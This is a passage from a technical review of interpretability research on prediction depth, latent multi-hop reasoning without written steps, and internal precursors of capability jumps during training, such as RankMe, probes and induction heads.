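| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared before the final answer on average, which is good evidence that the networks often take the two steps in order. The evidence that a late first step causes failures is weaker. The bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, but by only 0.2 layers in one of them, and it appeared slightly earlier in the other two. The averages also cover only the cases in which the method could find the bridge entity, between 41 and 78 per cent.

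Larger models did not consistently finish the first step at an earlier relative depth. For correct answers, that depth fell from 0.28 to 0.19 between the two LLaMA 2 models and from 0.17 to 0.14 between the two Pythia models, but rose from 0.28 to 0.34 between the LLaMA 3 models.

Biran and colleagues also found that in most of the models, information left the position of the bridge entity at an earlier layer in failures than in correct answers. In LLaMA 3 8B, they first detected it moving to the last position at layer 7.5 on average in failures and layer 10.2 in correct answers. That would fit a network that passes its result on before the result is ready. However, part of their test blocked this flow and checked whether the output changed. For correct answers, a change counted only if the model lost the right answer, while for failures any change in the text counted. The looser criterion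 for failures could by itself make the flow seem to start earlier.

Their most direct test was back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and continues the forward pass from there. The state then goes through the layers in between a second time. This corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and position.

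This shows that many of the failures were not due to missing knowledge. It probably overstates how many were due to timing, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and copying between some of them might have produced the right answer just by disrupting the wrong answer. Copying in states from unrelated prompts would show how often that happens.

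### Jumps without a shift between layers

Researchers can study the jump more closely in small models trained from scratch, because they can save checkpoints before, during and after it. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 2,000 made-up entities, each with 20 facts. The training data contained all the individual facts and some two-step combinations of them, and the test used combinations the model had not seen.

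The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new combinations had not exceeded 9.2 per cent by then. With about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. This is grokking, in which a model learns its training examples long before it generalises to new ones. The delay depended heavily on the data. With 18 two-step examples per fact, the model reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on new combinations before it had fully fitted the training data.

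Wang and colleagues could read the bridge entity at layer 5 from the point where the model had fitted its training data until the end of training, so the first step did not move to an earlier layer during grokking. However, the later layers came to use the bridge entity more. Replacing the hidden state that contained it with one from a different question had a very weak effect on the final answer at first and a much stronger effect after grokking. The model had probably started by memorising the answer to each combination, and only later learned to take the second step from the bridge entity.

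Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same thing in a similar eight-layer model. The bridge entity was not clearly readable at an early checkpoint, but it appeared at layer 5 by the time the model began to generalise, and it stayed there. They also tested whether the network represented an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it. They copied the layer 5 state for an entity from one fact into a two-step question that reached the same entity through another fact. Early in training, this swap usually made the answer wrong. The share of questions still answered correctly after the swap then rose together with accuracy on new combinations of facts.

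Both studies also included facts that the model had seen only on their own, never in a two-step example. In Zhang and colleagues' model, such a fact eventually worked as the first step but almost never as the second. The lower layers had learned all the facts, while the upper layers had learned only those that training had required as second steps. To check this, they stopped the last position from attending to the bridge entity's position in layers 6 to 8. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while a corresponding block in the same layers had little effect on single facts.

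These results suggest that, in the 32-layer example, the first step could instead stay at layer 20 throughout training while layers 21 to 25 gradually learned copies of the second facts. Accuracy would rise because the model could now look up the second fact after layer 20, but someone who tracked only the bridge entity would see no change.

Giving the upper layers the same weights as the lower ones should then help, because every fact would be available in both. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a looped transformer, which runs the same four layers twice. Accuracy rose from almost zero to 97 per cent when the second step used a fact that the model had seen only in isolation, and to 84 per cent when both steps did. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, the looped model scored 79 and 66 per cent in the same two cases.

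Something similar may happen when developers fine-tune large models on new facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The experiment did not test why, but a real fact appears in many contexts during pretraining, so it may be available in more layers than a fact learned briefly in fine-tuning.

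### What newer models can answer without written steps

Models can usually avoid the problem by writing out the bridge entity, which splits one hard question into two easy ones. To measure what models can do within a forward pass, researchers have to require an immediate answer and rule out shortcuts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) rules out shortcuts by excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

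The best controlled evidence on scale comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), which trained 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, mostly on a trillion tokens each. The prompt lists three people's birth years and then links other people to them, for instance by stating that Bob and Ann share a birth year. Asked about Bob, the model has to answer with the year at once, and guessing among the three years would score 33.3 per cent. All the 1.3- and 3-billion-parameter models scored within five points of that. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 per cent, but most of the advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

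This may be the beginning of a jump. It could also reflect a partial strategy, since a model that ruled out one of the three years and guessed between the other two would score 50 per cent. The larger transformers had more layers (32, compared with 24 and 26) and were also wider, so the result doesn't show whether the added depth or width helped.

All the facts were in the prompt, and the models answered one-step versions of the question almost perfectly. The difficulty therefore can't come only from which layers store which facts. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-step examples early in pretraining, which fits the finding that the mix of training data strongly affected when the small models generalised.

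Much stronger models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt tested models without written reasoning on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which a certain person died. GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 60 per cent. On three-step questions, the figures were 3.9, 7 and 34 per cent, and on four-step questions every model was at or near chance. The Gemini result is a little less certain because its developer offers no way to turn off written reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, and put the chance of a significant overestimate at slightly under 10 per cent.

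Newer models were not always better, since Opus 4 beat the later Opus 4.5. The companies don't publish these models' sizes or layer counts, so the results show progress across releases but not the separate effect of scale.

A larger gain came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts. Several prompts identified a city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model had to count the letters in that inventor's surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Each version of the question identified the city less directly than the last.

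| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As a capital on a named river | 70% | 0% |
| Through another city on that river | 62% | 4% |
| Through a famous person born in that other city | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy fell by 42 points in the last row, although the added step only requires recalling where Albert Einstein was born. A model this strong can surely recall that, so the drop suggests that it was running out of steps it could take before answering. These results come from four related prompts, each run 20 or 50 times, so they are weak evidence of how Astra does on two-step questions in general. But Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24.

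### More knowledge, better use of layers or longer reasoning

Greater knowledge can explain some gains, since a model can't combine facts it doesn't have, but a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failures in Greenblatt's tests. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7 per cent of the single-step questions, and 96.8 per cent of the multi-step ones when it could write out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, it scored below Opus 4's 31 per cent on the multi-step questions.

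How easily a model recalls a fact may matter more than whether it knows the fact. On a set of questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 per cent, although Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53. A familiar fact might be available at an earlier layer, which would leave more layers for the next step. If so, more knowledge and an earlier first step would be part of the same explanation.

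Models can also improve by using the same layers better. The clearest evidence comes from filler tokens. Greenblatt's figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended by counting from 1 to 300. Without the counting, Opus 4's score on two-step questions fell from 31 to 17 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 46. The counting lengthens the prompt but adds no sequential steps, so having too few layers does not explain all of these models' failures.

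Astra's network design may also have changed. Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer, so its later passes could look up facts in layers that an ordinary network would already have finished using. Zhang and colleagues saw this advantage in their small looped model. OpenAI attributes Astra's performance to greater intelligence, not recurrence. Subramani finds this explanation inadequate because it doesn't identify a mechanism.

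A longer chain of layers could also account for part of the gain. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a Google DeepMind measure of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. Subramani puts Astra's opaque serial depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The post estimates that Sol could manage two or three steps and Astra four or five. If each step takes a fixed number of layers, doubling the number of layers in sequence would produce about that much improvement, even if the model used each layer no better.

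Much of the progress in models that are allowed to write before they answer needs no change in depth. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes people, and tracks how quickly the length of tasks that models can do without written reasoning has grown. That length doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. Redwood Research reports that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then came from written reasoning. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that reasoning training barely changed the effective depth.

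Astra may have broken that trend. Early indications are that it can do tasks of about 30 minutes without written reasoning, while previous models managed two or three minutes. At roughly one doubling a year, that would be more than three years of progress in a single generation. Subramani at first suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems, but thought this less likely after Astra also did well on newly invented questions.

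### Gains that come and go during pretraining

A sudden gain in ability may not last. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracks two open model families, OLMo 3 and Apertus, on tests in which a superficial pattern competes with the right answer. In one test, the prompt contains solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next problem breaks the sequence, so a model that continues the pattern gets it wrong.

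The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81 per cent on this test after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. A researcher would report a large jump from the last two checkpoints alone, but no change from the first and last. Wen and colleagues call these reversals mode-hopping. Their test had 494 problems, and they averaged the results over four sets of worked examples, so chance can't explain a swing this large.

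Harsh metrics can't explain the swings either, because Wen and colleagues still found them when they measured the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers. Scores on ten standard datasets were stable over the same period. A single further training step hardly changed the model's answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

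One two-step test gives the model about 90 unremarkable facts about an unnamed historical figure, then asks a question such as who that person's doctor was. From 2 trillion tokens onward, the 32-billion-parameter model could identify the figure about 90 per cent of the time in one case, but its accuracy on the follow-up questions swung between 20 and 95 per cent from one checkpoint to the next. This resembles the small models that had the bridge entity at layer 5 but did not yet use it. The comparison is tentative because each figure had only five test questions, so one question could move the score by 20 points or more. The tests also measured only the model's answers, so the first step might have been moving between layers during this period without affecting the results.

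The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 followed the superficial pattern more consistently and on some tests never stopped following it. Larger models answered correctly more often but still had reversals, mainly on harder tasks. Wen and colleagues think that general and superficial ways of answering compete for the network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which prevails. As evidence, they continued training one checkpoint on data chosen to favour either the pattern or the arithmetic, and the model settled into the corresponding behaviour. It kept switching when the data was chosen at random.

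## Internal measurements that changed before an ability appeared

In the small models that learned two-step questions, researchers could read the bridge entity at layer 5 long before accuracy on new combinations rose. A precursor is an internal measurement that changes before the behaviour it is meant to predict. Several research teams have looked for one, and most found something that changed first. Finding such a measurement is easier than it sounds, because much changes inside a network early in training and hard abilities appear late.

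### What a precursor has to show

Suppose developers train 100 models, and 20 of them gain some ability. One internal signal appears early in all 100 runs, so it comes before the ability in all 20 cases. It is still useless for forecasting, because a model that shows it has the same 20 per cent chance of gaining the ability as any other. A second signal appears early in 18 of the 20 runs that gain the ability and in 8 of the 80 that don't. Although it misses two cases, seeing it raises the chance from 20 per cent to 69 per cent (18 in 26).

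To show that an internal signal predicts an ability, a study needs some runs in which the ability never appears, to check that the signal is usually absent there too. Researchers also have to choose the signal, and the rule for deciding when it changed, before they look at the runs that test it. Otherwise, with a dozen candidate measures and a free choice of threshold, they will nearly always find one that changed before the ability appeared. They should also compare the signal with the probabilities that the model gives to correct tokens, which can rise well before exact-match scores do and may give earlier warning than any internal measurement.

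### A collapse that comes before everything else

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) reports the most detailed search for a precursor. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once. The models had to copy, reverse and sort digits, compare numbers, tell odd from even strings of bits, add, find remainders (modular arithmetic) and multiply. Each task had three levels of difficulty. A task counted as learned once accuracy reached 50 per cent and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row.

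Billa's main measure, RankMe, estimates how many directions a layer's hidden states effectively use. For each task, Billa stacked the final layer's hidden states for 200 examples into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_i$, which describe how far the states extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Then

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

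Four equal singular values give a RankMe of 4, and a single nonzero value gives 1. Singular values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75.

RankMe fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task and model size, then recovered. For modular arithmetic, its lowest value was near 2 at every size, which fits an earlier finding that networks can represent remainders as positions on a circle. The models learned the three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) later, between steps 2,600 and 6,900 at the middle level of difficulty. Billa trained every size with three random seeds, and RankMe reached its low point before the ability appeared in all 54 combinations of hard task, size and seed.

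This is strong evidence about the order of events but weak evidence that the low point is a warning signal, because the low point comes early in every run. The learning rate's warm-up, during which the optimiser's steps grow to full size, ended at step 1,000 in every model. By the same rule, the end of the warm-up would also have a perfect record on the hard tasks at that level.

Cases in which a model never gained an ability are more informative, and they are evidence against RankMe as a precursor. The smallest model never learned to multiply two two-digit numbers, yet its RankMe for multiplication collapsed and recovered as it did everywhere else. Billa leaves this case out of the count of precursors.

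Pythia provides a clearer example. Billa screened seven additional benchmarks for a task that the 2.8-billion-parameter model learns late, and found one, a set of logical deduction puzzles about the order of several items. RankMe reached its low point of 7.8 at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still zero at step 10,000, then reached 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at step 143,000. Billa reports that the change in RankMe came about 49,000 steps before the ability. But the 410-million-parameter model showed the same signal and did not keep the ability. Its RankMe also reached its low point at step 32, at a similar value of 6.8, and its accuracy peaked at 28 per cent before falling to 4 per cent.

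The lead also depends on how one scores the behaviour. The table shows how often RankMe's low point came first on the hard tasks, for three definitions of when a model has learned a task. The first two use the log-probability of the correct answer, which rises smoothly during training.

| Model size | Log-probability halfway to its final value | Three quarters of the way | Accuracy of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
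| 405,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| 85 million | 22% | 78% | 89% |

The two 89 per cent figures in the last column probably reflect single-digit multiplication, which those two models learned during the collapse, by steps 900 and 500.

Billa rejects the halfway point as a definition of ability because accuracy there is typically only 0 to 15 per cent. That is reasonable, but the low accuracy also makes the halfway point a good early signal. In the 85-million-parameter model, the log-probability usually got halfway no later than RankMe reached its low point. Recording output probabilities would therefore usually have given at least as much warning as RankMe, and the warning would have been about the right task.

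RankMe separated easy tasks from hard ones 93 per cent of the time, but it predicted the order in which models learned the tasks within each group no better than chance. The choice of measure is also a concern, because an earlier version of the paper compared 13 candidates and found none with a precursor rate above 69 per cent across all model sizes. The extra seeds are a fair test of whether the result repeats, but only on the same eight tasks.

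### The same phases without an ability

Large language models go through the collapse too. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the final layer of OLMo and Pythia models and found three phases. The collapse coincides with the learning-rate warm-up. The hidden states then spread out over two to three times as many directions, and later concentrate again along a few dominant ones. (Their RankMe values aren't comparable with Billa's, because they use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Singular values of 3 and 1 would give 1.38 instead of 1.75.)

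In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose suddenly, mostly during the third phase. This happened close to when the models' outputs stopped becoming more similar to the statistics of short phrases in the training text. The geometry and the ability therefore changed at about the same time, so the geometry gives little warning of the ability. The geometry of OLMo-2 7B also expanded and contracted again later in training, so an observer would not know which contraction signaled the ability.

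Li and colleagues then reproduced all three phases in a tiny linear model that had no new ability to gain. The reproduction required only that some output classes were more common than others and that the hidden state had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Both conditions hold in every ordinary language model. When they removed either condition, the third phase disappeared. This is good evidence that the phases follow from the training objective and the data, and will occur whether or not the model is about to gain a particular ability. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

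A fall in RankMe isn't a reliable sign of improvement, either. RankMe fell steadily while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went through reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer than before when it had 256.

### A measure of the loss landscape

Billa also tested the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how the loss changes around the current weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights behave identically. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of the region of nearby weights where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its local minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC.

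With two weights and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, the second weight makes no difference, so the region is a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. A lower $\lambda$ means the weights can change in more ways without harming the model, so the solution is simpler in this sense.

Nobody can measure that volume directly in a real network. Billa instead ran 500 noisy gradient steps, with a penalty that kept the weights close to their starting point. Billa discarded the first 100 steps and averaged the rise in loss over the remaining 400.

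The LLC was tested only in the smallest model, where it peaked around step 400 and then declined continuously. Billa concludes that it is not a precursor because it shows no discrete event. But the peak came before the model had learned any of the hard tasks, the earliest of which it learned at step 1,600. If a minimum counts as an event for RankMe, a maximum could count for the LLC, which would then have the same perfect record. The contrast between the two measures therefore depends largely on which changes are counted as events. A figure caption in the paper also describes the LLC as rising together with accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with an early peak.

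Two other measures, the sharpest curvature of the loss and the diversity of gradients across batches, also changed before the ability appeared in all eight hard cases in this model, but they were much noisier. A fourth measure, the number of directions in which gradients for single examples point, changed first in only three of the eight.

### Whether the last layers change first

Billa found that later layers collapsed further than earlier ones in all 32 combinations of task and model size, across the four sizes that had at least four layers and measurements at every layer. For modular arithmetic in the eight-layer model, RankMe at the low point was 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last. Billa describes this as a collapse that starts at the output and spreads inward, but the reported figures show how far each layer collapsed, not which collapsed first.

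Billa suggests that the layers closest to the output receive the strongest training signal and so adapt first. To test this, Billa froze one layer's weights for the first 1,000 steps in the two-layer model. Freezing the second layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the first made it appear 8,000 steps earlier. With another random seed, freezing either layer delayed it. Two runs with no freezing learned the same task at steps 7,500 and 19,500, so chance alone can produce differences of this size. Billa agrees that the experiment provides no reliable causal evidence.

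Even if the output layers did collapse first, that wouldn't show where predictions settle. RankMe depends only on the singular values of a layer's hidden states, which don't change when all the hidden states are rotated together. The same rotation can completely change the logit-lens reading, because the lens compares hidden states with fixed rows of the unembedding. Two networks could therefore, in principle, have the same RankMe at every layer while one settled its predictions at layer 3 and the other at layer 8. A collapse this early may just mean that the model gives nearly the same output for every prompt, and depth measures are unreliable at that stage.

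Li and colleagues also measured RankMe in the middle layers of their models. The three phases looked similar throughout the network, so these measurements show no sign that computation moved between layers. Neither study measured prediction depth.

### Answers that a probe finds before the model gives them

A probe trained to find the right answer seems to give a more specific early sign of an ability than a general collapse does. At the last checkpoint before a model learned each task, Billa's linear probes on the final layer recovered between 70 and 99 per cent of the answer tokens, while the models themselves got at most about half the answers right.

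Part of this gap comes from scoring, because Billa scored the probes on single tokens and the models on whole answers. In two-digit addition, the smallest model's probe got 75 per cent of the tokens right, and the model got 43 per cent of the sums right. A model that got each digit right 75 per cent of the time, independently, would get 56 per cent of two-digit answers and 42 per cent of three-digit answers right. The gap in copying is more convincing. The probe recovered 81 per cent of the tokens, and a model with that accuracy on each token, independently, would copy about 35 per cent of five-digit strings correctly, but the model copied none.

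*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) avoids the scoring problem by using one-token answers. An invented example of its task would be a prompt that lists six pairs, such as "Mara: paint" and "Jonas: sweep", adds some distracting words and ends with "The task for Mara is:". Choosing at random among the six listed tasks would be right 16.7 per cent of the time.

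Over the training of Pythia-1.4B, the probe's accuracy rose from 26 to 97 per cent, while the model's own accuracy reached 61 per cent. At the final checkpoint, the probe identified the right task in 95 per cent of the questions that the model got wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha had planned in advance to test whether the probe's accuracy began to rise earlier than the model's. The two starting points differed by only about 15 per cent in training steps, and the confidence interval included no difference. The probe was also already above chance at the first checkpoint, so its true starting point is unknown. The probe was therefore right more often than the model, but there is no good evidence that its accuracy began to rise earlier. This result matters because the timing test is the best designed among the studies here.

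A model's output scores can contain the right answer even when the model picks the wrong one. Suppose the correct choice $Z$ is 0 or 1, and the model gives the two options scores of 0 and $Z - 2$. It always picks the first option, but $Z$ can be computed exactly from the second score. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore compared a decoder trained on the final hidden state with one trained only on the model's scores for the candidate answers. On the finished model's errors, the hidden-state decoder did no better than the score decoder. Both were right less than a fifth of the time, so this is a weak test, but other probe studies should include this control.

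In their intervention experiment, they pushed the hidden state at a middle layer towards the correct answer and then ran the remaining layers. This repaired 9 of Pythia-1.4B's 324 errors at step 1,000 and 239 of its 298 errors at step 8,000, so the later layers had become able to use a correct answer supplied from outside. The increase would have been a largely misleading sign that the model would soon answer correctly by itself, because its unaided accuracy on these questions rose only from 25.5 per cent at step 8,000 to 32.3 per cent at the end of training. The layer that received the push differed between checkpoints, which may account for some of the early increase in repairs.

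Ravulapalli and Chadha found one trend across layers: the gap between the probe's accuracy at its best layer and at the last layer widened steadily over seven checkpoints, to 32 percentage points. Comparing probe accuracy across layers shows where the correct answer is easiest to read, but not where the model's own prediction settles.

### Parts of a circuit

A model can also develop the parts of a method before the method works. In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, such as sentences labelled "positive" or "negative". *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho et al., 2024) divides it into three steps. First, the model gathers the meaning of each sentence at the token just before its label. Then attention heads (the separate units of an attention sublayer) copy that information to the label. Finally, other heads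 find the labels of similar sentences and copy them to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer.

Cho and colleagues detected the first step by checking whether sentences with similar hidden states were also close in a separate model built to compare sentences. They detected the other two by counting the heads that attended unusually strongly to the relevant tokens. In Pythia 6.9B, tested on one set of labelled sentences, all three steps were present before training step 10,000, but accuracy rose above chance only at around training step 50,000.

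The three steps all strengthen gradually, and in-context learning appears only after all of them have reached a high level. To use the apparent 40,000 training steps of warning, a forecaster would have needed to know in advance what level was required. The heads in the second step also copy information from each token to the next in any kind of text, so finding them is weak evidence about in-context learning in particular.

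There is better evidence that the steps matter once a model has them. In Llama 3 8B, blocking the third step in every layer lowered accuracy from 68.6 to 58.3 per cent, while blocking the same number of random connections barely changed it. The timing was measured in Pythia, a different model, so this experiment doesn't show that Pythia's early components caused its later ability.

Cho and colleagues plotted the strength of each of the circuit's three steps by layer at several Pythia checkpoints. This shows where the parts of the circuit are, but not the layer at which the model reaches its answer. They also applied the unembedding to every layer of Llama 3 8B and found that accuracy rose from chance to nearly 100 per cent around layer 18 of 32, after all three steps had taken place. Applying it to the Pythia checkpoints between training steps 10,000 and 50,000 would have shown whether the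 layer where accuracy rises changed as the ability appeared.

### A trend across layers that came from scale

Probe accuracy can also level off too early to be useful. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on OLMo-2 1B to tell sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy reached about 95 per cent by step 4,000 and stayed there until the last checkpoint, at step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured each layer's fragility by adding random noise to its hidden states and recording the smallest amount that pushed the probe's accuracy below 60 per cent, with a smaller amount indicating a more fragile layer.

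This measure kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. Late layers tolerated 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but their hidden states are also about eight times larger. If every number in a hidden state doubles, the probe can tolerate twice as much noise without being any better. The difference between layers is therefore not enough to show that information becomes more secure in the late layers as training continues.

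Reblitz-Richardson checked this by rescaling every layer to the same size. The ratio between late and early layers fell to about 2, and even that may reflect the shape of the hidden states' distribution. The change over time also mostly disappeared. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average tolerance fell from 18.3 to 4.7 in raw units, but rose from 13.8 to 15.0 after rescaling. Tao and colleagues had to make a similar correction when they measured the effect of skipping layers, so any internal measurement that depends on the size of the hidden state needs this check before anyone concludes that it shows a trend.

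The study compares probes with each other. It doesn't track a task score or prediction depth, so it can't show that a change in fragility comes before an ability appears.

### Forecasting by fine-tuning weaker models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) predicted when an ability would appear without measuring anything inside the network. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they took models that scored at chance on a task and briefly fine-tuned them on it. Fine-tuning made the jump in performance appear in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it to weaker models still. By measuring how far the jump moved, they could estimate where it would appear without fine-tuning.

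They describe the score of a model with pretraining loss $L$, fine-tuned on $D$ examples, as

$$\text{score} = A\,\max\big(E(D) - L,\; 0\big) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

$B$ is roughly the score from guessing, $E(D)$ is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and $A$ is how steeply it rises after that. They fitted the other constants to the weak models, then set $D$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

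For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 1, and scores start to rise at a loss of 2.20 with 10,000 fine-tuning examples and at 2.10 with 1,000. Each tenfold cut in data then lowers the threshold by 0.10. With ten examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, scores should start to rise at a loss of 1.90, which the developers may not reach until they train a larger model.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, using checkpoints from OpenLLaMA models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Their predictions were within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the jump occurred, in some cases using only models trained with a quarter of the compute that the jump required. Late in pretraining, lowering the loss by 0.1 nats can take a lot of extra compute, so the forecasts were less precise than that figure may suggest.

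This is still a more useful forecast than any of the internal measurements provides. It gives a specific threshold with a range of uncertainty, using only models that cannot yet do the task and no information about their layers. But Snell and colleagues chose tasks on which they knew a jump would occur, so their test doesn't show how often the method would predict a jump that never comes. The internal measurements have the same weakness. The method also requires training examples for the ability, which may be hard to find for abilities that no model has yet.

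### Prediction depth across a capability jump

No published study appears to have tracked prediction depth through a capability jump. The closest work is two studies of small models that learned to answer two-step questions, and Okada and colleagues' readings of a single prompt in Pythia-70M. The two small-model studies tracked the bridge entity instead of the final answer.

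## Could a shift in depth give early warning of a new ability?

Since nobody seems to have tracked prediction depth through a capability jump, the case for using it as a warning rests on an argument and not yet on a result. The argument has five premises:

1. Researchers can measure depth reliably at every checkpoint.
2. Depth shifts before the model's behaviour does.
3. The shift points to a particular ability.
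4. It comes early enough for a developer to act on it.
5. All of this also holds for the strongest models.

A warning system depends on all five being true. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33 per cent.

### Measuring depth at every checkpoint

The measurement takes little compute. A logit-lens reading needs only one forward pass, and Reblitz-Richardson probed dozens of OLMo checkpoints in about six hours on Apple hardware. Many checkpoints are also publicly available. According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), Ai2 has published 267 for the 16-layer OLMo-2 1B alone.

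Reliability is harder to achieve, because the unembedding changes along with the rest of the model. In both OLMo-2 7B and Pythia, He and colleagues found that it reorganises within the first few per cent of training. Using an unembedding from another checkpoint doesn't always help. In Pythia 1B and 6.9B, a linear probe could detect from early hidden states whether a subject was singular or plural at a stage when no intermediate checkpoint's unembedding could produce the right verb from those states. The settling rules can also fail, as the KL rule of Hu and colleagues did on one small model. Still, this premise is probably true after the first few per cent of training, provided the architecture and lens stay the same.

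### What would have to move first

The best evidence that an internal measurement can give early warning of an ability comes from attention heads rather than depth. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied induction, in which a model continues a repeated passage by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. Induction requires a previous-token head, which adds to each position information about the token before it, and an induction head in a later layer, which uses that information to find the token to copy.

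Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The alarm went off when a first-layer head attended strongly enough to the previous token. It came before the ability in all 30 runs, by a median of 975 steps, and the order of the alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the runs gained the ability (a Spearman correlation of 0.977). A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was 50 steps, so it mostly detected the jump in ability as it happened. Howe then set the forecasting rule in advance, including a 300-step window for the jump, and tested it on new runs. The jump fell inside the window in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a new language.

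Unlike a head's score, prediction depth describes the answer the model gives, and before the jump that answer is wrong. A researcher could instead track the layer where the correct token ranks highest, but that token may rank poorly at every layer until the jump.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found jumps almost as abrupt as that. They used ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the gain. The earlier model mainly lacked the right attention patterns, and heads can learn those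 without the answer first settling at a different layer. In the small models that learned two-step questions, the bridge entity also stayed at layer 5 as accuracy rose. Internal signals can therefore appear before a new ability, but the closest cases give little reason to expect a shift in depth to be one of them.

### Which ability is coming

A developer can make depth more specific by measuring it on examples of a single task, but a change in that measurement may not mean the model has improved at the task. Howe showed that a signal can mislead in this way even when researchers understand its mechanism. In a second artificial language, the previous token helped to predict the next one whether or not anything repeated. Howe trained ten models on this language under conditions that ruled out induction, and all ten set off the alarm because the previous-token head was useful even without induction.

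The false alarms stopped when Howe also required a small early rise in the model's copying performance at the same checkpoint. All ten models that could learn induction met both conditions, with a median warning of 1,900 steps, and none of the ten blocked models did.

Depth would need a similar second condition. A model's answers to arithmetic problems might settle two layers earlier because it had become better at arithmetic, become familiar with the format, or started to guess common numbers. Only the first would raise its score much.

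### Enough time to act

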